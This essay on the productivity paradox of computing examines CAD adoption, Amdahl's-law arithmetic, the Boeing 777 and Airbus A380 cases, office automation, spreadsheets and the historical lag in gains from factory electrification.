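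Teaching can help people use efficient methods, at least in software other than CAD. In *Strategy-Based Instruction*, Bhavnani, Peck and Reif compared two versions of a course for first-year science and engineering students at Carnegie Mellon University. Both groups learned the same commands in the same class time, but one also learned general methods, such as acting on many objects at once and then correcting the exceptions. In a test afterwards, these students used an efficient method at 69% of opportunities, compared with 43% for the others. The two groups did equally well in exams on the commands. Arts students improved by a similar amount, from 37% to 58%.

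The students were using UNIX, Word and Excel rather than CAD, and only about half of those in the science and engineering course volunteered for the test. The researchers counted how often students chose an efficient method, but did not measure how much time it saved. Even with teaching, the students failed to choose an efficient method in nearly a third of the cases where they could have, and unlike the architect, they had no habits from years at a drawing board to unlearn.

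## Why faster drawing did not make whole projects equally faster

The time saved on a whole engineering project depends on both how fast the new tool is and how much of the project's time is spent drawing, because faster drawing does not shorten meetings, tests or factory visits.

### The formula for a partial speed-up

Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, an American computer designer who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to people. Let p be the task share, the fraction of a project's hours that the tool can speed up, and let s be the speed-up, so that s is 3 for a productivity ratio of 3:1. If the project used to take one unit of time, the other tasks still take 1 − p, and the faster ones take p/s instead of p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

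overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If drawing takes 20% of a project's time and becomes three times as fast, the project takes 0.8 + 0.067 = 0.867 of its old time, a speedup of about 1.15 times. If drawing takes 45%, the project takes 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.7 of its old time, a speedup of about 1.43 times. As drawing time approaches zero, the speedup approaches a limit of 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the original project time spent on drawing.

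| Task share | Gain if the tool is 3 times as fast | Gain if it is 10 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 45% | 1.43 | 1.68 | 1.82 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

If a tool that triples speed is used on 20% of the work in a project, replacing it with an infinitely fast one raises output by only another 8%. Using the original tool on 45% of the work instead would raise output by 24%. Vendors mostly advertised speed, but most buyers had more to gain from a tool that covered more of the job.

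The formula assumes that other work takes as long as before, but firms that used CAD found that it could take more time or less. Suppose the task share is 45% and the tool is three times as fast, but the other tasks take 10% longer because people have to look after the computers. The gain falls from 1.43 to 1.32. If the tool instead prevents mistakes, and the other tasks take 20% less time, the gain rises to 1.69.

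### How engineers spent their days

To estimate p realistically, we need to know how engineers spend their day. Murotake and Allen (1991), in *Computer Aided Engineering and Project Performance*, surveyed 116 engineers on 32 projects at two American electronics companies. One made defence equipment, and the other was the research division of a computer manufacturer, where even the secretaries had powerful workstations. On average, the engineers spent about 45% of the day on technical work and about 40% communicating, which included meetings, writing, reading and looking for information. Murotake and Allen also cite an earlier study by Miller and Kelley, which suggested that technical work could take as little as 20% of an engineer's time.

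Neither figure is quite the right task share for CAD. The 45% is probably too high, because technical work includes building and testing prototypes, which drawing software does little to speed up. But computers also helped with communication. The engineers spent about a quarter of their computer time on documents and messages, and word processors had halved the time some firms took to produce technical documents. An estimate for all of an office's computer use would need a larger task share than one for CAD alone, and probably a smaller average speed-up.

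Murotake and Allen also collected results from other firms. A manufacturer of cathode-ray tubes produced three times as many drawings per hour a year after it adopted computer-aided design (CAD). People at six other companies thought that project productivity fell at first, by up to 25% depending on how the firm introduced CAD, and then levelled off at a gain of about 25% after three or more projects. The two results are compatible. If drawing takes 30% of a project's hours and becomes three times as fast, the formula gives a project productivity of 1 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 1.25 times the original. The companies were different and the project figures were impressions, so the close match may be luck.

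Murotake and Allen then compared how much each project's engineers used computers with how well the project did. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Projects that used computers more were more likely to stay within budget (0.33). More computer use went with less innovation in the early phase, when engineers were still working out ideas (−0.30), but with more innovation in late development (0.35). These relationships roughly cancelled out, so computer use had no significant relationship with innovation across the whole project.

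Murotake and Allen's explanation is that most programs supported one method and made it easy to copy an old design, which hinders engineers who have yet to define the problem. Later work is more routine, so software can do it quickly and leave engineers time to improve the product. This is plausible, but 32 projects are too few to establish it. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the differences between projects, and the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.6 because the sample is so small. The result for early work was statistically significant only by a looser standard than researchers usually require. Murotake and Allen also compared several phases and outcomes, so some correlations were more likely to look meaningful by chance.

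Even a precise correlation would not show that computers caused the difference. Good managers might both buy better computers and control spending better. A team with an unusual idea might use computers less because no program suits it. Staying within budget is also an odd measure of productivity, because a manager who expects computers to save money may set a smaller budget. The survey does suggest that computer use was not the main factor in whether projects succeeded, since even a correlation of 0.6 would leave almost two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

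### Hours lost around the workstation

Some companies found that CAD created new work for designers and their colleagues. In *Productivity Linkages in Computer-Aided Design*, a chapter of a National Research Council book on the productivity paradox, Harris (1994) asked when faster designers make a faster organisation. He drew mainly on his and Steven Casey's 1987 study of a large aerospace company. The company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on CAD, and its designers had several years' experience with it.

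The company had about 1,500 designers and 300 workstations. Nearly all of the designers had taken the basic training, but about half seldom or never used CAD. Harris and Casey surveyed the 250 who used it most. This group averaged 27.8 hours a week at a workstation and another 3.5 hours waiting for one. If CAD made them three times as fast and they got nothing done while waiting, the waiting alone reduced their productivity ratio from 3:1 to about 2.7:1.

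Harris calculated that the other 500 regular users had about 10 hours a week each. They probably found it hard to become fast, since designers estimated that reaching an adequate standard took 9.4 months of training and practice. In a study of 25 Canadian sites, the figure was 4.7 months, perhaps because the work there was simpler. The aerospace designers also had to relearn parts of the system when the company installed a major software update a few months before the survey, and the new version had faults.

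Many designers complained that they felt cut off from supervisors and senior colleagues. An experienced engineer walking past a drawing board could look at the sheet and point out a problem. Workstations were often in a separate, dimly lit room, and users had to concentrate on the screen. Research from before CAD found that engineers got about half their information from personal contacts. Managers at British firms had complained to Raphael Kaplinsky that drafters spent much of the day talking, but the drafters probably learned what to draw from some of that talk.

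Designers doubted that their supervisors knew enough about the software to plan the work or give useful advice. Designers also became more specialised. More than 60% of those who built three-dimensional models spent at least 80% of their time doing so. Specialising would have helped them work faster, but it also meant that more people had to fit their work together and finish it in the right order.

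The company also needed programmers, maintenance workers, trainers and people to coordinate between departments. Harris does not say how many, but any calculation of the department's productivity should include their hours. In a hypothetical firm with one support worker for every ten designers, including the support workers' hours lowers the figure for output per hour by 9%.

Harris and Casey collected 3,929 comments from designers, but they did not measure how much the department produced. Harris presents the effects of isolation, specialisation and poor supervision as untested hypotheses. The study gives hours only for waiting, and these are based on people's own estimates. It is therefore useful for identifying where a gain might disappear, but not for estimating how much was lost.

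Harris describes a 1991 study by Liker, Fleischer and Arnsdorf, *Fulfilling the Promises of CAD*, in which none of the companies made major changes to their organisation when they introduced CAD. They replaced their drawing boards but managed design as before. Designers also made little use of the advanced features that promised the largest gains.

Several senior designers at the aerospace company thought that CAD had more potential for communication than for drawing. Robertson and Allen (1993), in *CAD system use and engineering performance*, found some support for this in a survey of 75 engineers at two manufacturers of gas turbine engines. The engineers could use CAD to design parts, analyse them or communicate with other people, and use of the communication features was strongly related to engineering performance.

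According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, one measure of performance was how well designs transferred to manufacturing, with fewer engineering changes counting as a better transfer. A three-dimensional model could plausibly help, because a production engineer can rotate it on screen and notice that a spanner will not reach a bolt. But engineers who are good at their jobs may consult their colleagues more often, whether or not they use CAD.

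### Chip design

Electronics firms reported larger gains, partly because software could do much more of their work. IBM cut the development time of its 3081 mainframe by more than two-thirds with computer-aided engineering, according to an article that Murotake and Allen cite. If the rest of the work took as long as before, the tasks that the software sped up must have taken at least two-thirds of the original development time, even if the software made them instant. But the figure measures elapsed time, which IBM could also have shortened by putting more people on the project.

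In chip design, programs had taken over a series of connected jobs by the early 1980s. They listed the connections in a circuit, worked out routes for the wires and prepared the masks, the stencils manufacturers use to print a circuit onto silicon. Each program could use the previous one's output without anyone redrawing it. Programs called silicon compilers generated a chip's layout from a description of what the chip should do. Murotake and Allen say these compilers did in a few hours what had taken several months with simpler software.

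Even in 1981, the electronics firms that INPUT surveyed could not have designed their most complex circuits by hand. The largest chips now have more than 100 billion transistors. An engineer who drew one transistor every second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 14,000 years to draw them all, not counting the time to check them. Customers got the benefit of computer-aided design through better computers and phones, and productivity statistics can miss such improvements.

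### The Boeing 777

Boeing's 777 airliner was a success even though computer-aided design made the drawing slower. Glende (1997), the aircraft's chief engineer for systems, reported in *The Boeing 777* that engineers needed about 60% more effort to produce a digital design than an equivalent two-dimensional drawing, so s in the formula was about 0.63. He blamed slow computers, which sometimes took minutes to respond, and the new need to make several models of a part for different users.

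Boeing accepted this because it was trying to save money elsewhere. On earlier aircraft, factory workers often discovered that the design put two parts in the same space or that a part did not fit. Engineers then had to change the design, and later changes cost more because they could mean new tools, scrapped parts and work done in the wrong order. When Boeing launched the 777 in 1990, it aimed to halve change, error and rework.

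Boeing made everyone on the project use the same program, Dassault Systèmes' CATIA. Engineers modelled each part as a three-dimensional solid and shared it with colleagues before it was finished. The computers could then assemble the parts into a virtual aircraft and show where they collided. This virtual aircraft replaced the full-size physical model that Boeing would otherwise have built. Checking the fit of parts was also one of the CAD functions that Harris and Casey's designers rated most highly.

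Boeing changed its organisation too. It set up as many as 238 teams, each responsible for one part of the aircraft and led jointly by someone from engineering and someone from manufacturing. The teams also included people from purchasing, maintenance and finance, and often from suppliers and airlines. Each team's full-time members worked in the same place. Before the factory made a valve, someone representing mechanics could object that nobody would be able to reach it. A separate group checked that the teams' work fitted together.

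Boeing's 777 had about 60% to 90% fewer design changes and fitting problems than its earlier 767. On a typical 777, workers had to alter four or five of about 1,700 hydraulic lines because they did not fit, while aircraft designed without digital models needed hundreds of such alterations. Boeing projected that its new methods would reduce the cost of the whole programme by 15% to 20%, even though development cost more.

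If, for example, design drawings had previously accounted for 10% of the programme's cost, 60% more effort would have raised them to 16% of the old total. To reduce the total by 15%, Boeing would then have had to cut all its other costs from 90% to 69% of the old total, or by almost a quarter.

Glende worked for Boeing, and the overall saving was still a projection two years after the first delivery. Boeing introduced the software, the teams and much more thorough testing at the same time, so we cannot tell from its results how much each contributed. Glende called the teams "absolutely essential". Even with the teams, engineers sometimes spent many hours refining a design and then had to start again because a requirement arrived late. By 1997, faster computers and better software had reduced the extra effort of digital design from 60% to less than 10%.

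### The Airbus A380

A few years later Airbus used software from the same family for its A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft, and ended up with wires that did not fit. Airbus made sections of the aircraft in France, Germany, Britain and Spain. Its chief executive had asked engineers in all four countries to use one design system, CATIA version 5, but those in Germany stayed on version 4. According to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006), they also entered their work into the shared digital model in ways that distorted it.

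The A380 had about 98,000 wires and 40,000 connectors. When workers began to install them, some wires were too short to reach from one section to the next, and others were too thick to bend where the model showed them bending. The Seattle Times is probably wrong to describe version 4 of CATIA as two-dimensional, since Boeing had used CATIA for three-dimensional design years before. The trouble more likely came from passing models between the two systems. TravelMole's *A380 to be delayed by at least another ten months* reports that Christian Streiff, who ran Airbus when it announced the longest delay, blamed incompatible tools for designing the wiring.

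Using matching software would not have prevented every problem. Tom Williams, a senior Airbus executive, gave other causes in AIN's *Airbus gets to grips with wire woes* (2006). The model did not allow properly for aluminium wire, which becomes shorter than copper wire when it bends, so a cable that ran the length of the aircraft could end half a metre from its connection. Everyone using the same model would have got the same wrong length. Williams said designers had also underestimated how much airlines' requirements would vary and change.

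National rivalry made the problems harder to fix. French workers suspected that their German colleagues had hidden the difficulties to protect their jobs, and senior managers were busy fighting for control of the parent company. By December 2006 more than 1,000 engineers from Hamburg were in Toulouse, where workers strung wires by hand as new designs arrived. They also had to record each change in the production documents and the digital model.

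Airbus had planned to deliver 25 A380s in 2007 but reduced this to one. Harrison's *Airbus superjumbo disaster to cost £3bn and thousands of jobs* (2006) put the cost of the delays at €4.8 billion. According to DW, Airbus trained its Hamburg engineers on the software used in Toulouse. AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet* reported that Airbus planned a common system for all its sites.

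### Why the results differed

Boeing probably did so much better than Airbus mainly because people in its other departments could rely on the digital model. Drawing speed does not explain the difference. Boeing's toolmakers, production planners and maintenance writers all worked from the same design data, and some factory machines took their instructions from it. Similarly, a chip designer's layout becomes the pattern for the mask. In an ordinary drawing office, CAD often produced only a paper drawing. The next person read it, checked it and copied figures from it much as before, so the software could not save her time.

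Mistakes can also do more harm in a shared model, because other people may design parts around them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Digital Design* warns that digital designs can look complete before they are, and that the ease of making changes tempts engineers to keep tinkering. A rough pencil sketch clearly leaves details to be worked out, but on a screen a wire of the wrong length looks as finished as one of the right length.

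Two aircraft are not enough to prove that a reliable model made the difference. Boeing did most of its design work in the Seattle area, while Airbus had to divide work among countries whose governments cared where the jobs went. The A380 was also larger, and its wiring was unusually complicated. Most firms also have less to gain than either company from avoiding parts that don't fit. An architect who designs house extensions may occasionally find a clash between a pipe and a beam, and a builder can often fix it on the spot.

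Still, the 777 shows how timing drafters can mislead a firm. Someone who timed Boeing's engineers at their workstations in the early 1990s would have found that CAD slowed them down, and might well have advised the company to return to two-dimensional drawings.

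## What offices did with the time that computers saved

At Boeing, drawing took longer and the savings came later, in the factory. In ordinary offices, computers often did save time at the desk. People very often used that time to produce more information, because drafts, tables and reports that had once been too expensive to prepare were now cheap.

### Punched cards and the 1890 census

The US Census Office took until 1887 to finish tabulating the 1880 census, according to the Census Bureau's *Tabulation and Processing*. Clerks did the counting with only a simple mechanical aid, and the office abandoned many planned cross-tabulations, which count people by two or more characteristics at once, such as age and occupation. The population was growing, and officials feared they would still be counting the 1890 census in 1900.

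In 1888 the office held a contest for a faster method. Three contestants processed the same 1880 returns from four areas of St Louis. One of them, an engineer and former census employee named Herman Hollerith, recorded each person as a pattern of holes in a card. To count the cards, an operator pressed a set of metal pins onto each one. Where there was a hole, a pin passed through it into mercury and completed an electric circuit that advanced a dial. The Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine* gives the contestants' times.

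| Stage | Hollerith | Fastest rival time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the data | 72.5 hours | 100.5 hours | 1.4:1 |
| Tabulating it | 5.5 hours | 44.5 hours | 8.1:1 |
| Both | 78 hours | 145 hours | 1.9:1 |

The contest is the best evidence of what the machine itself contributed, because every entrant counted the same people and covered the same questions. Hollerith tabulated eight times as fast as his nearest rival but finished the whole job less than twice as fast, since his clerks still had to punch the cards.

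Once clerks had punched the 1890 census cards, further tables took little extra labour. A clerk could punch about 500 cards a day, and the Computer History Museum's *Making Sense of the Census* puts the number of cards at 60 million, so the punching took about 120,000 working days. An experienced operator could read 80 cards a minute, so one run through every card would take about 1,560 eight-hour days. Even at a quarter of that speed, an extra run would need only about 5% as much labour as the punching.

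With Hollerith's tabulators, the census office had published ten times as much information by December 1891 as at the same point a decade earlier, according to WETA's *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator* (2024). The general count was nearly complete by August 1891. Estimates of the time saved range from six weeks to three years, probably in part because some people compare the 1890 count with the actual count of 1880, and others with how long it would have taken to count the larger 1890 census by hand.

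The amount of money saved is just as uncertain. The contest's judges expected the machines to save nearly $600,000, while WETA says processing costs fell by $5 million. The larger figure is hard to believe, because the entire 1880 census, including door-to-door enumeration, cost only about $5.8 million.

The 1890 census cost about $11.5 million, or about 18 cents per inhabitant, up from about 12 cents in 1880. If costs had risen only in proportion to the population, which grew from 50 million to 63 million, the total would have been about $7.3 million. Much of the additional spending, more than $4 million, probably went on fieldwork and on new questions, such as those about mortgages and Civil War service. Counting the answers by hand would presumably have cost still more, so the machines could have saved money even though the cost per inhabitant rose.

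Hollerith also kept some of the gain. According to the Franklin Institute's *Case Files*, he charged so much to lease his machines for the 1900 census that the Census Bureau stopped using them afterwards and used slower equipment while it developed its own.

### Forecasts for the automated office

Office forecasts of the 1970s mostly concerned typing and paper. "Word processing" at first meant moving typing from secretaries to a central pool of specialists with automatic typewriters. Walter Kleinschrod, who edited an office-management magazine, suggested that a well-run pool might work 500% to 1,000% faster. He also quoted findings that a secretary might spend only 19% of her time typing and proofreading. If these had taken no time, she could have done at most 23% more work.

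On June 30, 1975, Business Week published experts' predictions about the office of the future. George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, correctly expected to have a screen and keyboard on his desk in 1995 (Business Insider, *40 Years Ago, This Is What People Thought*). Vincent Giuliano of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little wrongly predicted that businesses would be using less paper for records and letters by 1980 and would handle most records electronically by 1990 (reprinted in Memphis Communications Corp, 2014).

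Later forecasts extended to managers and professionals, whose time cost more. In about 1980 the consulting firm Booz Allen found that managers and professionals spent half their time on activities not directly related to their jobs, and a quarter on activities it considered unproductive. It concluded that automation could save them about 15% of their time. *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), a report to the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, found the same percentage repeatedly in the office plans and cost-benefit studies examined for it. The report accepted that the savings were real but found the figure hard to document.

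An average like this covers large differences between people. At AFHRL, a US Air Force research laboratory, Booz Allen found that professionals spent from 4% to 32% of their time on clerical tasks. If software had done all of this work, the professionals with the least of it could have produced 4% more, and those with the most 47% more.

In 1984, the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin made the most detailed forecast. They calculated that with rapid automation, the American economy of 2000 would need 20 million fewer workers to produce the same goods than it would with older technology. It would need 45% fewer clerical workers and 41% fewer managers.

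Their figures for secretaries show how they reached such large numbers. They assumed that word processing would affect 70% of secretaries and 80% of those secretaries' time, and would save 80% of the time it affected. Multiplying these gives a saving of 45% of all secretarial hours. They expected other office machines to save another 12%, leaving 43% of the original hours.

The share of time is the weakest of these assumptions. If typing and dictation took 21% of a secretary's time, as Kleinschrod's findings suggested, word processing would save only about 12% of secretarial hours. Leontief and Duchin's overall forecast also depended on how fast demand would grow. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that if firms wanted much more information as it became cheaper, the extra work could cancel the labour savings.

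### Faster workers and more work

The sociologist Paul Attewell asked managers at 187 firms in the New York area what had happened when they computerised particular tasks, such as paying bills, entering orders or analysing loan risks (Attewell, 1994, *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox*). In the 489 changes for which he had complete figures, output per worker rose by 78% and the volume of work rose by 76%, on average.

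The firms would have needed 44% fewer hours for these tasks if the volume of work had stayed the same, but it rose by 76%, so they needed only about 1% fewer. The effects on jobs were similarly small. Employment on the task fell in 19% of cases, rose in 20% and stayed the same in the rest. Across all the firms, job gains slightly exceeded job losses.

The figures rely on managers' estimates and count useful work and waste alike. A 76% increase could mean that a firm entered more orders because it had more customers, or that it wrote more memos about the same orders, which would benefit it much less, if at all.

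Attewell believed that much of the growth was paperwork. He noted that the number of American managers nearly doubled, from 7.3 million in 1972 to 14.2 million in 1988, and thought that firms had used part of their savings on clerks to pay for more expensive staff. This counts against Leontief and Duchin's forecast that managers would be among the main savings. It does not strictly disprove the forecast, which compared the number of managers firms would need with the number they would need without automation.

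### More drafts and better-looking documents

When corrections meant retyping a page, writers had a reason to stop revising. In the early 1970s, a word-processor operator in Illinois warned in a letter to the magazine Business Automation that the new machines would lead to endless rewriting. A controlled study by Card and colleagues, which Attewell describes, later found that people composing on a word processor made nearly five times as many changes as people writing by hand. Independent experts judged that fewer than half of the refinements to the text made it easier to understand. The finished documents were no better than the handwritten ones.

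In World Economic Affairs (1999), the economist Jeremy Leonard reviewed experiments from the early 1980s in which professionals wrote letters on word processors instead of drafting them by hand for a secretary. The letters cost about as much as before, because highly paid people spent longer on them. But professional typists who switched from typewriters to word processors became much more efficient. They were copying text that someone else had written, so they had little opportunity to keep improving it.

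Brian Pentland found a similar pattern among more than a thousand auditors at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, who had laptop computers. The auditors said the computers improved the quality of their work but not its speed. Their case files showed no gain in speed from any of the software, and some programs were associated with slower work. Many staff believed that a word-processed report would make taxpayers more likely to accept an unfavourable result, but Pentland found no such effect.

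Auditors used word processing more in large and disputed cases, which take longer anyway, so the software may not have caused all the delay. The finding about taxpayers is more useful because it compares the result the auditors hoped for with the one they got.

### More reports and messages

Offices also took on work that nobody had had time to do before. The Office of Technology Assessment cites some evidence that, at large law firms that introduced word processing, the number of support staff grew several times faster than the number of lawyers. Insurers used computers to send bills every quarter or month instead of once a year. Monthly billing meant twelve times as many bills for the same policy, but it also made insurance easier to afford for people with low wages.

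Other work arose because computers in other organizations had produced more paper. In the early 1970s, hospitals and doctors began to print bills by computer, and patients sent insurers many more duplicates. The insurers needed computers to avoid paying the same bill twice. Employers who bought group insurance also began asking for detailed breakdowns of every dollar spent, and insurers who could not supply them lost clients.

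Email made it easy to use up other people's time. Suppose a manager spends five minutes on a message and copies it to 30 colleagues, who each take two minutes to read it. The message takes up 65 minutes of staff time, but the manager notices only the five spent writing it. Attewell also watched employees email colleagues who sat a few yards away, because people in the office had come to regard speaking to a colleague as an interruption. People can speak up to five times as fast as they write, so some messages took longer to convey than before, although the colleague could finish a task without being interrupted.

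### Spreadsheets

VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, went on sale in 1979. When a user changes a number in a spreadsheet, the program recalculates every figure that depends on it, so an analyst can see in seconds what happens if sales fall by 10%. With paper and a calculator, she might have needed an afternoon and would have tried fewer possibilities.

Jeffrey Kottemann and colleagues tested whether trying more possibilities led to better decisions. They asked managers and business students to plan a production schedule, some with a spreadsheet for testing alternatives and some without. Those with the spreadsheet did no better, and in some experiments they did worse, but they believed they had made better decisions. They still believed this after the researchers told them about the method's limits.

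Other experiments on such tools gave mixed results, including some clear improvements, so spreadsheets may well help with some kinds of problems. Still, the experiments are a reason to distrust surveys that ask managers whether a system has improved their decisions. Managers at several of the firms Attewell studied spent many hours, often at home, preparing spreadsheets and charts to justify buying a machine, when an earlier generation might have written a short memo.

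Changes in employment fit this growth in analysis. NPR's Planet Money reported in 2015 that the United States had lost about 400,000 jobs for bookkeepers and accounting clerks since 1980 and gained about 600,000 for accountants. Spreadsheets and accounting programs took over much of the adding up, which had been most of a clerk's job, while faster calculation gave accountants more figures to interpret. But the economy also grew over those 35 years and financial rules became more complicated, so we cannot credit spreadsheets with all the new jobs.

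### The paperless office

Office paper use in the United States grew twice as fast as the economy in the decade after 1979, according to a source that Attewell cites. Word processors and laser printers had made it easy to print a clean copy of every draft, and photocopiers had made it easy to give everybody a copy. Demand for office paper fell only after about 2000, some 20 years later than Giuliano had predicted.

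Paper also had uses that early forecasts overlooked. *The Myth of the Paperless Office* describes a manager at a high-technology laboratory who kept stacks of paper on every surface and could find any document within seconds. According to American Heritage, he had to hide the stacks in a closet whenever the head of the company visited, and then worked much more slowly for a week or two. An electronic office would have slowed him down too, at least until he had a computer that could find documents as quickly.

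### Landauer's case against bad software

The psychologist Thomas Landauer, who had led research on computer users at the telephone laboratory Bellcore, thought the main problem was the software. In *The Trouble with Computers* (1995), he argued that computers had worked well where they replaced people entirely, as in calculating bills or connecting telephone calls. They had helped much less when people used them to write, plan or look things up, because the programs were hard to use and often did not do what the job required. He wanted designers to watch ordinary people use a program, fix what went wrong and test it again.

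Landauer's group had tried this with SuperBook, a program for reading books on a screen. Students searched a statistics textbook for answers, some on paper and some with SuperBook, and the researchers improved the program between tests. With the best version, students found answers faster and more accurately than with the printed book, and they wrote better essays. The text was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the way the program presented it.

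Another test, at the New York telephone company NYNEX, showed what a firm could lose by skipping this step. The company planned to buy new workstations that it expected to make its operators faster. Wayne Gray, Bonnie John and Michael Atwood analysed each part of handling a call and predicted that operators would be slower on the new machines. A trial with real calls confirmed their prediction.

CAD users had similar complaints. The aerospace designers Harris surveyed rated their software mainly by how easily and consistently they could use it. They liked the tools for positioning objects in 3D, but called the procedure for adding dimensions to a drawing "cumbersome and confusing".

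The people who chose a firm's software often did not have to use it. They tended to compare lists of features, so vendors kept adding more. Employees also had to relearn each new version and deal with its faults. Attewell mentions offices that moved their typists from Wang machines to WordStar and then to WordPerfect within five to ten years. By 1989 more than a million Americans worked in computer specialties, and many other employees spent part of the day solving their colleagues' computer problems.

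Relearning probably took less time than it seemed to the people doing it. A typist who lost 100 hours to a new program every four years would lose an average of 25 hours out of about 2,000 a year, or little more than 1%. Support staff's time and everyday faults would add to that, but Attewell had no measure of the total.

Attewell's survey also weakens Landauer's argument that bad software was the main obstacle. If it had been, output per worker should have risen only slightly, but managers reported a rise of 78%. The two men may have been describing different kinds of work. Most of Attewell's examples were routine tasks with predictable steps, such as processing orders. Landauer was more concerned with writing and searching, and the tax auditors' experience supports him there. Still, more usable software would not have stopped firms from ordering more reports, and might have encouraged them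 to.

### Whether the extra work was worth paying for

Economists who doubted the more pessimistic accounts replied that researchers might be missing the benefits of computers. *Information Technology and Productivity* (1992), a review of the early research, attributed the apparent shortfall in productivity at least as much to poor measurement as to bad management. Brynjolfsson and Hitt likewise argued in *Beyond Computation* that these benefits are often intangible and unusually hard to measure.

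*The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* points out that a rising number of office workers does not prove waste either. Suppose a delivery firm hires one person to plan routes by computer and then needs two fewer drivers. A larger share of its staff now works in the office, and its productivity has risen.

Competition can also pass a gain to customers without raising the firm's profits. Banks installed cash machines, but their rivals soon did too, so they could not charge much for the service. Customers made smaller and more frequent withdrawals, and banks did not manage to employ fewer tellers. Judged only by the banks' accounts, the machines might look like a failure, although customers could now get money at midnight.

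Attewell accepted that customers benefited from such services, but thought many firms used computers mainly to take business from each other. His best example was American Hospital Supply, which put ordering terminals in hospitals. Its sales rose from $915 million in 1974 to $3.4 billion in 1984, while its operating expenses stayed at 25% of sales.

The steady percentage does not prove his conclusion that the firm had become no more efficient, because the percentage depends on prices as well as costs. If the firm had halved the cost of handling each order and competition had halved its prices, expenses would still have been 25% of sales. The figures also leave out the time hospital staff saved on ordering.

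To tell valuable work from waste, we need evidence of what the work achieved. Counting documents is not enough. Asking the people who produce them is not enough either, because both the auditors and the spreadsheet users overestimated how much their computers helped them. Willingness to pay is better evidence when buyers know what they are getting. Timothy Bresnahan used it to estimate that mainframe computers were worth at least 1.5 to 2 times their cost to financial firms and their customers between 1958 and 1982. But he had to assume that the firms knew what the computers were worth when they bought them, which is part of what is in dispute.

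Comparing kinds of spending within one industry avoids that assumption. Peter Weill studied 33 business units that made valves and found that units performed better if they spent more on computers for routine transactions, such as orders and bills. Spending on email, accounting and other general information systems had no detectable relationship with performance, although it took 56% of the money. With only 33 units, he could easily have missed a modest benefit. Better-run firms may also have been quicker to automate their billing, which could explain the link between transaction spending and performance.

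A firm could get a clearer answer about its own reports by experiment. It could stop sending a monthly report to a randomly chosen half of its branches for a year, and compare their costs and sales with those of the other branches. It should also count the hours staff save by not writing or reading the report, because even a useful report can take more time than it is worth.

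## Why firms had to reorganise before computers paid

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David argued that computers would do little for productivity until firms also changed their departments, jobs and procedures. An office could use computers to write more memos and reports without changing any of these. David compared computers with electric motors, which American factories began using in the 1880s. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, after many firms had redesigned their factories around motors.

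### From one steam engine to a motor for every machine

In a steam-powered factory of the 1880s, a single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceilings. Leather belts connected these to shorter shafts, and the shorter shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. When the engine or a main shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or the whole factory.

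Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982) uses engineers' accounts from the time to describe how electric motors changed factories. At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor in the basement, near the old steam engines, drove 1,200 looms.

During the 1890s some firms began to use several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors and about a mile of shafting. A firm could now switch off one department while the others worked, and could design its building more freely. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company put its workshops in six wings, which would have been hard to reach with belts from a central engine.

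In the last step, called unit drive, firms gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work required and use cranes to carry materials through the space that belts used to fill. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that firms could build lighter, single-storey factories, because the structure no longer had to hold up heavy shafts.

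Cheaper power explains very little of the gain. Power typically made up 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so even free electricity would have cut costs by 3% at most. When the US Government Printing Office gave each of 13 presses its own motor, it used 12% less electricity per printed impression. But its chief electrician reported that the pressroom's output rose by 15%, which was worth far more. The office also found room for 40 more presses without enlarging the building. A cotton manufacturer in Rhode Island reported that its output rose by more than 25%, with fewer defective goods.

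The formula for a partial speed-up would have badly underestimated these gains, because unit drive also changed how people moved materials, adjusted machines and laid out rooms. But some of the people who reported large gains made or sold electrical equipment, so a typical factory may have gained less.

The table shows how far productivity gains lagged behind the adoption of motors. The productivity figures are based on indexes in Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

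| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour, change over previous ten years | Output per unit of capital, change over previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | +15% | −10% |
| 1909 | 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1919 | 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1929 | 78% | +72% | +52% |

The electric share rose by 48 percentage points between 1899 and 1919, while productivity growth slowed slightly. The share rose by only 25 more points in the 1920s, when output per hour grew by 72%. The number of motors was evidently a poor guide to how much firms gained from them.

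Unit drive was slow to spread for several reasons. Each motor had to be powerful enough for its machine's hardest task, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with one motor per group of machines. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their models. Electricity from power companies became widely available only in the 1910s. David and Wright also point out that many old factories still worked well enough that it did not pay to replace them.

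Nobody counted how many factories used each system. Devine inferred, partly from textbooks and engineers' debates, that unit drive became the main system only after the First World War. The claim that unit drive spread as productivity surged is therefore less well supported than the figures for electric power as a whole.

### Other causes of the surge in the 1920s

David and Wright found that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already grown unusually fast in the 1910s. Such a broad change suggests a common cause, and electrification is a good candidate because nearly every industry used power.

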